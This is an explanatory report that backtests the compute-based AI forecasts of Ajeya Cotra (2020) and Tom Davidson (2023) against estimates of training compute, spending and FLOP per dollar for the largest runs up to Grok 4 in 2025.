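# How compute-based AI forecasts from 2020 to 2023 compare with what happened by 2025

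## What is a compute-centric forecast, and how can one be tested?

A compute-centric forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) estimates when AI will reach some level of ability from how much computation developers can afford to use in training it. Two of these forecasts shaped much of the debate about AI timelines in the early 2020s, and both came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" might become affordable, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In 2023 Tom Davidson built on it with a model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it. Both reports give figures for the 2020s, and by the end of 2025 enough of the decade had passed to check them.

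### Training and its cost

Modern AI systems learn by trial and error. Developers start with a neural network whose internal numbers are random, show it an example, and adjust the numbers according to how wrong its answer was. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a network that uses a million labelled pictures to learn to tell dogs from cats. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. A bigger network needs more arithmetic per example, and a harder task needs more examples or longer ones.

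The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a round figure of about 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an OOM.

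Physical compute is the number of operations a training run performs. How many operations a developer can buy depends on price-performance, the FLOP obtained per dollar. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of the hardware side of Cotra's model, suggests estimating this roughly by dividing the operations a rented cloud chip performs in an hour by the hourly rent, which already includes electricity and the provider's profit. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed, and Cotra assumes they achieve about a third of it. Leaving out this correction would overstate FLOP per dollar by about half an OOM, even with the same chip data.

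Willingness to spend means the compute cost of the most expensive single training run in a given year, which is much smaller than a company's whole compute budget. In the discussion under *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 reworking of Davidson's model by John Crox, one comment compares an estimated $400 million training cost for GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's total compute bill of $7 billion in 2024. Confusing the two measures would create an apparent forecast error of more than an OOM solely because they are defined differently.

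Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year as researchers find better methods. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten used with 2020 software. A run of 10²⁵ physical FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Forecasters can instead count only physical compute and divide the requirement by ten, which gives the same forecast date.

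That one multiplier has to account for a lot. Davidson assumes that developers will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing methods, and he lists the omission of data and training environments as a limitation of his framework. If a new idea made possible something that no amount of 2020-style training could have achieved, no finite multiplier could represent its effect.

### The core equation

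Both models rest on one product:

effective compute in the largest training run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency equals 1 in the base year. The training requirement is the compute it would take to train the target system with the base year's algorithms. The forecast date is the first year in which the product reaches this requirement.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates in OOMs per year add. If growth is steady, the number of years until the requirement is met is the distance to it in OOMs divided by the OOMs gained each year. The following example uses invented round numbers and a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

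| | 2020 | OOMs gained per year | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 10 million | 0.3 | 320 million | 10 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 0.1 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 0.6 | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |

The gap in 2020 is 6 OOMs and closes at 0.6 OOMs a year, which takes 10 years, so the forecast date is 2030. Physical compute reaches only 10²⁸ FLOP by then, and better algorithms supply the remaining factor of 100.

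A seemingly small change in a yearly growth rate can move the forecast date more than a seemingly large change in the compute requirement. If the requirement is ten times larger, the date is 20 months later. If the requirement stays the same but algorithms improve by 0.4 OOMs a year instead of the forecaster's 0.2, the date moves from 2030 to the middle of 2027.

(A warning about units. Cotra tends to state growth as doubling times, Davidson uses instantaneous rates, and later commentators often use yearly multiples. A quantity that doubles every three years has an instantaneous growth rate of 23%, multiplies by 1.26 each year and gains 0.1 OOMs a year. For slow growth the percentages nearly agree. For fast growth they don't: a tenfold yearly increase is 900% in ordinary usage and 230% as an instantaneous rate.)

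### What Cotra and Davidson added

Nobody knows the training requirement, and the main contribution of Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was a way to guess it. Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and uses several quantities from biology, called biological anchors, that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce general intelligence. The lowest anchor is the computation in a single human lifetime of learning, and the highest is the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution. The anchors in between are estimates for training a network about as computationally powerful as a brain. She calculates these by multiplying the operations the network performs per second of experience, the length of experience it needs before it gets useful feedback, and the number of such experiences. Her biggest source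 of uncertainty was the length of experience needed before feedback, which she calls the effective horizon length. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

The result is a probability distribution, so the forecast gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the compute affordable in that year. In the example above, if half of the distribution lay below 10³⁰ FLOP, the forecast would give a 50% chance by 2030. Cotra's distribution spans more than 20 OOMs, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. The comment also reports her statement that she spent most of her time on the distribution and relatively little on spending, chip prices and algorithms. Those three are the quantities that anyone can check after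 five years.

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but replaced her steady growth with a model in which research spending improves chips and algorithms. AI takes over a growing share of that research, so progress speeds up as the target comes nearer. He also added a lower threshold, the effective compute needed for AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. The ratio between the requirements for 100% and 20% is the effective FLOP gap, and takeoff lasts roughly as long as it takes to cross that gap. Because both models use Cotra's distribution, they are not independent tests of it, and any error in it affects both.

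People relied on these models largely because they had few alternatives. Karnofsky, who helped found the organisation that employed Cotra, called her method the best available "best guess estimate" for transformative AI, but acknowledged that it needs many uncertain assumptions and has nothing like the history of climate modelling. In a follow-up, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set limits on the plausible dates, a use less affected by errors in the central estimate. *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from the AI trends research institute Epoch AI, reported anecdotally that the results were already informing work in AI governance. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI also coded Davidson's model and put it online so that visitors could enter their own parameters. One review of Davidson's model,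 posted with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, calls it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI [artificial general intelligence] takeoff".

### Backtesting a frozen forecast

In this report, a backtest compares a forecast, as originally published, with later outcomes. This differs from fitting a model to past data, where the modeller chooses parameter values that bring the curve close to known observations. A flexible enough curve can fit almost any data, so the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* measures accuracy only on data that were not used in the fitting. In climate science, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) points out that "hindcasts", model runs over past years, are not always independent of the tuning of the model's parameters. It therefore tests old projections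 only on the years after each was published.

Freezing these forecasts takes some care. Cotra warns in her document that she may edit it substantially, and her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, describes the estimates as "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, a revision that should be judged as a 2022 forecast and not used to improve the score of the 2020 one. Davidson's report came out in June 2023, so its agreement with data from 2020 to 2022 counts as fit, and only the period since publication tests it. The same applies to Crox's 2025 update, because its new inputs come from measurements of the period being evaluated.

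Researchers can check spending and chip prices against records, and they can estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need for the same performance. But they can't observe the training requirement until somebody builds the target system. Until then, each large training run that falls short gives only a rough lower limit. If a run competently used 10²⁷ effective FLOP and did not produce transformative AI, the requirement is presumably higher than that.

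Hausfather and colleagues had to separate two similar sources of error when they tested climate projections. A temperature projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modeller misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Of the 17 projections they tested, 10 were consistent with observed temperatures. When they instead compared the relationship between warming and the factors driving it, which removes the effect of the emissions guesses, 14 were consistent, so some of the apparent failures had come from the inputs.

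An ex-ante forecast uses only what was known at the time, while an ex-post forecast uses the true later values of the inputs. According to *Forecasting with regression*, another textbook chapter, comparing the two helps to show whether an error came from the inputs or from the model. The ex-post forecast is legitimate for diagnosis but should not be used as a score. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation*, a set of course notes, lists the use of known future inputs among unfair ways to "improve" a forecast. To diagnose Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, we would put the measured spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress into each frozen model and leave its training requirement unchanged. We could not then check the result against the outcome, as was possible with climate models, because thermometers had recorded the warming but nobody has yet recorded the arrival of transformative AI as Cotra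 defined it.

Forecast errors, like growth rates, are easiest to handle in OOMs. The error is the base-ten logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast. Suppose spending was about three times the forecast (+0.5), FLOP per dollar was half (−0.3) and algorithmic efficiency was ten times (+1.0). Effective compute is the product of the three, so the errors sum to +1.2 OOMs, which means effective compute was about 16 times the forecast. The corresponding percentage errors (200% over, 50% under and 900% over) can't be combined by adding them.

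A test should check whether each input was too high or too low, as well as whether the total was right, because errors can cancel. Several climate models from the 1970s were too sensitive to the factors driving warming, yet projected temperatures about right because they left out every driver except carbon dioxide. An AI forecast could likewise look accurate because it overestimated spending and underestimated algorithmic progress. Errors in the inputs can also be linked. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) still multiplies training compute by an algorithmic multiplier, but has the multiplier grow with the compute that developers use for experiments. If something like that is true, a forecaster who underestimates spending will tend to underestimate algorithmic progress too.

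### Level errors and rate errors

A forecast for 2025 can be wrong about the level reached by that year, the yearly growth rate, or both. These errors have different consequences. The table compares the invented forecast above with two invented outcomes.

| | Effective FLOP in 2020 | OOMs gained per year | Effective FLOP in 2025 | Reaches 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10²⁴ | 0.6 | 10²⁷ | 2030 |
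| Right level, wrong rate | 10²³ | 0.8 | 10²⁷ | late 2028 |
| Wrong level, right rate | 10²⁵ | 0.6 | 10²⁸ | spring 2028 |

Someone who checked only the 2025 level would judge the forecast in the middle row correct. But its 2020 figure was too high and its projected growth was too slow, and the two errors cancel in 2025. By 2035 the outcome is 2 OOMs above the forecast. In the bottom row, the forecast is off by a factor of ten in both 2025 and 2035. A level error shifts the predicted date by a fixed amount, while a rate error shifts it more the further away the target is.

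Cotra's projections start in 2025, as Epoch AI explains, because she expected training runs to scale up rapidly between 2020 and 2025 and grow more slowly afterwards. She therefore made one claim about how large training runs would be in 2025 and another about how fast they would grow from then on. Astral Codex Ten compares yearly growth in effective compute, which was 3.6-fold in the forecasts and 10.7-fold as measured. Those rates equal 0.56 and 1.03 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a difference that would add up to 2.4 OOMs between 2020 and 2025. Cotra's figure for training compute in 2025 was not necessarily too low by anything close to that much, because she had already allowed for rapid growth before then. Data from 2026 will provide the first direct test of her slower rates.

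## What did the two models say about 2020 to 2025?

Cotra gave direct figures for 2025. She expected the year's most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars, and she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The size of the run follows:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is physical compute, and the price already accounts for chips running at about a third of their rated speed. Davidson's forecast for 2025 is less direct, and most of it has to be inferred from the thresholds and growth rates in his model.

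### Cotra's path to 2025 and beyond

In mid-2020 the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, a system that the AI company DeepMind built to play the computer game StarCraft II. Cotra estimated that it used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. She guessed that companies had privately spent between $2 million and $8 million on a single run. She expected the most expensive run to cost about $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. The figure for the end of 2020 was also a forecast, because she wrote most of the report before July 2020, according to her announcement of the draft.

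An increase from $20 million to $1 billion in five years is fiftyfold, or about 2.2-fold a year. Growth is fastest at the start, with a fourfold rise in 2021 and then about 1.9-fold a year. After 2025, Cotra projected that spending would double every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. She reasoned that the big AI companies each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow more, so a single run might cost the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She set a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

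Her own reasoning supports a doubling time of two years, though some secondary accounts give 2.5. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, a two-year doubling gives about $180 billion in 2040, and a 2.5-year doubling gives $64 billion. Only the first fits "low hundreds of billions". The choice doesn't affect the forecast for 2025 and changes the one for 2026 by about 7%.

The forecast for chip prices is simpler, with FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, or growing 1.32-fold a year. Extrapolating back from 2025 at that rate gives 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, which is also what AlphaStar's cost and size imply. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes that Cotra considered her price forecasts fairly unreliable after 2040, but that caveat doesn't apply to the 2020s.

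Together, these inputs imply that the largest training run grows about 2.9-fold a year until 2025 and 1.9-fold a year afterwards. This is a drop from 0.46 to 0.27 OOMs a year, all of it from slower growth in spending. The forecast is about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026 and about 9 × 10²⁷ for 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with answers from a forecasting tournament. It compares the 2025 level and the later growth rate separately because they were separate inputs.

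Cotra's model takes spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress as single numbers, so its final probabilities don't reflect uncertainty about them. This is the main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, which also calls the chip-price forecast too optimistic. We can measure how far each input missed, but without error bars we can't say whether a miss fell inside the range Cotra thought likely.

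### Six guesses at the training requirement

All of Cotra's stated uncertainty about the biological anchors concerns the training requirement. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she said she defined this requirement through a proxy, the cost of training one model that would transform the world if people deployed copies of it everywhere. The model would have to be general-purpose, but not necessarily full AGI.

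Three of Cotra's six anchors describe the same hypothetical network. Her central estimate for the human brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed the network would use ten times that because she judged the designs of 2020 to be crude. From the proportions of existing networks, she inferred that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She assumed that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8.

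The three versions differ only in effective horizon length, and the requirement rises in proportion to it. In the short version, the horizon ranges from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium version covers from there to about 12 days, with a median of roughly 9 hours, and the long version covers from there to 32 years, with a median of about a year. A year is a million times longer than 32 seconds, so horizon length accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long requirements.

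The genome anchor still assumes brain-sized computation, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and horizons of several years. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact network. She kept the anchor partly because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training needs long horizons.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are not based on the network. For the lifetime anchor, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10²⁷ to allow for human designs being inferior, and a further correction brought it to 10²⁸. She did not lower the evolution anchor to account for ways engineers might improve on natural selection, although she thought there were some.

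| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 | Gap left by the forecast 2025 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 1.0 OOM |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 3.9 OOMs |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 6.4 OOMs |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 7.1 OOMs |
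| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 10.6 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 13.6 OOMs |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – | – |

The last column shows how far the run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls short of each median, calculated from Cotra's inputs with algorithms improving at her rates from 2020. In 2025, the shortfall is a factor of ten even for the anchor that requires the least compute, to which she gave a 5% weight. For the medium-horizon anchor, which she thought most likely, it is a factor of more than ten million.

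Her rates of algorithmic progress were slower than the 16-month halving in the study she mainly relied on, because she expected researchers to find it harder to cut the compute needed for a transformative model than for a standard benchmark. Over five years, her rates give a 2.7-fold to 5.7-fold gain, depending on the anchor. The caps have little effect before about 2040, because a steady two-year halving takes 20 years to use up 3 orders of magnitude.

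The weights are judgements, and Cotra acknowledged that they could be quite different. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. She gave a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough and thought 25% was also defensible.

Cotra lowered the probabilities at the low end of the requirement distribution, which particularly affects the forecast for the 2020s. She argued that if AlphaStar's compute, or somewhat more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it or at least made a great deal of money trying. She therefore set the probability of a requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability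 and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The training run forecast for 2025 falls within the range where she reduced the probability. Her argument was reasonable for amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020, but it is weaker for larger amounts, because nobody had tried a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra's model also keeps its weights fixed. She listed several ways researchers might shorten horizons, including human feedback, breaking long tasks into short ones, and training on short tasks whose lessons carry over to longer ones. She thought these were more likely to bring the horizon down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. Because her model's weights are fixed, it can account for this kind of progress only through the halving times.

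(Anyone rebuilding the forecast should take the weights from the report. The spreadsheet that Cotra linked for readers to fill in is a template, separate from her best-guess version. It contains placeholders: 17% on every anchor, a two-year halving for all of them and no chance that they all fail. Copying it would more than triple her weight on the lifetime anchor.)

### The dates that came out, and the 2022 revision

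Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her forecast can never exceed 90%, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if all six anchors proved too low.

These are the chances that some developer would be able and willing to pay for the training run. They leave out data shortages, difficulty making a model reliable, and political or economic disruption, all of which could delay the outcome, as well as cheaper routes to the same result. Cotra thought these omissions roughly cancelled out around the median, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the earliest defensible median was 2040 and the latest was 2080.

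In August 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median to 2040, the early edge of that range. She also thought her estimate of FLOP per dollar had been too low by about a factor of ten, and she was less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. The first change raises the 2025 forecast and the second lowers it. With ten times more FLOP per dollar, a $1 billion run would rise from 4 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a $100 million run would still come to 4 × 10²⁶. Multiplying the new FLOP per dollar by the old spending figure therefore doesn't give her 2022 forecast.

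### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson's end point, AI that could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, is more demanding than Cotra's. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of his study, defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a human brain performs, such as a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak. It weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adopting it and could make the necessary changes within a year. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace the people doing it. The definition concerns what AI could do, so slow adoption by businesses in 2025 would not count against the forecast.

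In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson raised Cotra's requirements tenfold to match the higher bar. He also cut the chance that training would take more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. His median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He guessed 10³² FLOP for AI that could perform 20% of tasks, so the effective FLOP gap was 10,000-fold.

Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for that guess was thin and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2, and he thought two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about 5 OOMs. He got about 2 OOMs when he extrapolated from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans. He considered anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

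In Davidson's model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms before it can do everything else. If AI has automated a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the factor approaches 1/(1 − *x*)³ but goes no higher, because the tasks people still do limit output. Automating half of all tasks would therefore multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating a fifth would multiply it by about 1.25 to 2.

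The feedback loop, which was the new part of Davidson's model, has very little effect before 2025. He discarded simulations in which the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. At 1% the formula gives a boost of between 1% and 3%, and at 5% between 5% and 17%. Data from 2023 to 2025 therefore mainly test his assumptions about human investment.

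### What Davidson assumed about investment

His model has a turning point, which he called "wake up", when investors and governments recognise what AI is worth and investment surges. It comes when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a January 2023 post presenting a draft of his study, he equated that share with about $3 trillion a year of added output. AI was far from that level when he wrote, with estimates of its annual revenue running from $10 billion to $100 billion. He thought it might be adding more than $3 trillion a year by 2030.

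Before wake-up, the people and equipment used for chip research grow at an instantaneous rate of about 4% a year, and the people working on algorithms at about 20%. After wake-up, these rates rise to 17% and 25%. He used past data to estimate how much progress research produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research yields about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, a number called the returns to software research, *r*.

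The value of *r* depends on how fast algorithms had been improving, and Davidson followed Cotra on this. Most measurements he knew of showed algorithmic efficiency in particular fields doubling every one to two years. He assumed a slower doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter to AGI and called this conservative. He estimated that assuming faster progress would have moved his AGI forecast two to five years earlier.

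After wake-up, algorithms double in efficiency every 2.2 years. FLOP per dollar doubles about every 3 years at first, then faster as the additional research accumulates. World spending on AI chips also doubles about every 3 years, while developers devote a rapidly growing share of those chips to the largest training run. Davidson gave that share's growth as "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but the two figures don't match, because a 72% instantaneous rate doubles the share each year and tripling it would require 110%. The 72% rate fits better with the total he reported, in which effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and 0.4 once it reaches its limit.

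At those speeds, crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes about 8 years. Davidson's full simulation includes bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out, which lengthens takeoff to 12 years. Adding automation then shortens it to 5 years.

We have to interpolate to get a figure for 2025. Davidson put the largest run so far at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In his best-guess scenario, full automation arrives in 2044 after a five-year takeoff, so the largest run must reach the 20% threshold of 10³² FLOP around 2039. That is 7.5 OOMs in 16 years, an average of 0.47 a year. At this pace, the largest run would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute at the end of 2025. Growth before wake-up was probably slower than the average, so the scenario's figure for 2025 is probably lower. If we assume the fastest rate in his simple calculation, 0.7 OOMs a year, the figure is about 4 × 10²⁶.

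Both numbers are below the 1.1 to 2.3 × 10²⁷ that Cotra's inputs imply when her physical compute of 4 × 10²⁶ is adjusted for algorithmic gains since 2020. Davidson forecast an earlier date than Cotra for a harder target, but his model started from a lower level and implied less effective compute in 2025. Even in his fast case, the largest run is more than 5 orders of magnitude short of the 20% threshold.

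### The two forecasts side by side

| | Cotra (2020) | Davidson (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Transformative AI becomes affordable | AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks |
| Training requirement, 2020 algorithms | Anchor medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | Median 10³⁶ FLOP; 10³² for 20% of tasks |
| Growth in spending on the largest run | 2.2-fold a year to 2025, then 1.4-fold | Steep rise after wake-up, then doubling every 3 years |
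| Ceiling on that spending | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | About 1% of world GDP |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 3 years after wake-up, then faster |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubling every 2 to 3.5 years, with caps | Doubling every 2.2 years after wake-up, then faster with automation |
| Largest run in 2025, physical FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Largest run in 2025, effective FLOP (derived) | 1.1 to 2.3 × 10²⁷ | About 8 × 10²⁵; 4 × 10²⁶ at the fastest rate |
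| 20% of tasks automatable | – | About 2039 (best-guess scenario) |
| 10% chance of reaching the target by | 2031 | 2029 |
| 50% chance of reaching the target by | 2052 | 2043 |

Davidson's probabilities come from 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. They give a 1% chance of full automation by the autumn of 2025, 20% by 2032 and 80% by 2070. The median simulated takeoff lasts about 3 years, compared with 5 years in his best-guess scenario, partly because the effective FLOP gap tends to be smaller in the simulations and partly because AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy in some of them.

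Sources give different medians for Davidson's forecast, mostly because they describe different calculations. The single scenario with his best-guess inputs reaches full automation in 2044, and the median of the simulations is 2043.3. The sometimes-cited figure of 2040 may come from an optional extension, in which developers make up for a smaller training run by running the finished system for longer. Davidson estimated that this would move the best-guess date about five years earlier, from 2044 to 2039.

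He also compared the two models at the same training requirement. With 10³⁶ FLOP, Cotra's method gives 2050 and his gives 2044. With 10³³ FLOP the dates are 2043 and 2038, and with 10³⁹ they are 2062 and 2050. He attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI systems that fall short of AGI and about two to faster growth in spending, partly offset by some smaller changes. The comparison somewhat understates the difference because his target is harder to reach than hers.

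The training requirement affected the forecast more than either change did. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, the same as Cotra's short-horizon anchor, the median year for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the chance of reaching it by 2027 rose to 10%.

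## Did spending, chip prices and training compute follow the forecasts?

The largest known training run up to the end of 2025 produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra had forecast 4 × 10²⁶, which is very close given that the computation used in the largest runs grew more than a thousandfold in five years. Her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were both less accurate. The run cost less than half the $1 billion she expected, but each dollar probably bought two to three times as much computation as she had assumed.

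### The largest runs, from GPT-3 to Grok 4

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | About $5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | About $50 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6 to 2 × 10²⁶ | About $400 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About $490 million |
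| *Cotra's forecast* | *2025* | *4 × 10²⁶* | *$1 billion in 2020 dollars* |

Apart from GPT-3's compute, which OpenAI published, all the outcomes in the table are outside estimates. Epoch AI makes them in three ways. If a developer has disclosed a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, Epoch AI calculates the compute from those two numbers. If there is evidence about the chips and the length of the training run, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Otherwise it estimates compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models where it knows both. When Epoch AI tested this last method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.

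Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute depend heavily on the method. Its benchmark scores suggest 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also has evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and $400 million. If the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, as Cotra assumed, the total is 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the benchmark-based estimate.

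The hardware-based estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute seems more believable than the benchmark-based one. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the run needed more compute than one cluster could supply and that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The benchmark method also tends to underestimate the compute of models that perform poorly for their size, and GPT-4.5 was disappointing in some areas.

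Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knows about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled it up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. It priced those hours in two ways, once at a rental rate of about $2 an hour and once by adding up the chips' depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. This agreement doesn't confirm the number of hours, because both calculations use the same 246 million, and if xAI used half as many, both prices would halve.

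The Grok 3 estimate gives some support to the overall level of training compute, since Epoch AI classes it as "high-precision" and it would slightly exceed Cotra's forecast on its own. But it also relies on statements from xAI. If both Grok estimates were double the true values, the largest training run of 2025 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Cotra's forecast would be 0.2 orders of magnitude too high instead of 0.1 too low.

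### Two errors that nearly cancel

Cotra's forecast was in 2020 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about 24% over the next five years. Grok 4's cost of $490 million is about $400 million in 2020 dollars. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by this gives 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, about three times her forecast of 4 × 10¹⁷.

If 246 million chip-hours produced 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as that division assumes, each chip averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is 57% of the H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is high for such a big run. Training in lower precision, which raises the rated speed, could explain the high figure, or one of the two estimates could be wrong. The last column of the next table keeps the chip-hours but uses Cotra's assumption that chips run at one-third of their rated speed.

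| | Forecast for 2025 | Grok 4, as estimated | Grok 4, chips at a third of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (2020 dollars) | $1 billion | $400 million (−0.4 OOMs) | $400 million (−0.4 OOMs) |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ (+0.5 OOMs) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (+0.3 OOMs) |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ (+0.1 OOMs) | 2.9 × 10²⁶ (−0.1 OOMs) |

In both versions, Cotra overestimated how much developers would spend and underestimated how much compute each dollar would buy. These errors offset each other, so the forecast for total compute was nearly right.

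The error in FLOP per dollar is the less certain of the two. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars for two Chinese companies and assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives almost 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per 2020 dollar, only about 20% above Cotra's forecast. Her price error could thus be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 OOMs, depending mostly on how efficiently the biggest developers use their chips. (Denain and Wu chose low values partly because the H800, the chip in their calculation, has slower memory and connections than an H100.)

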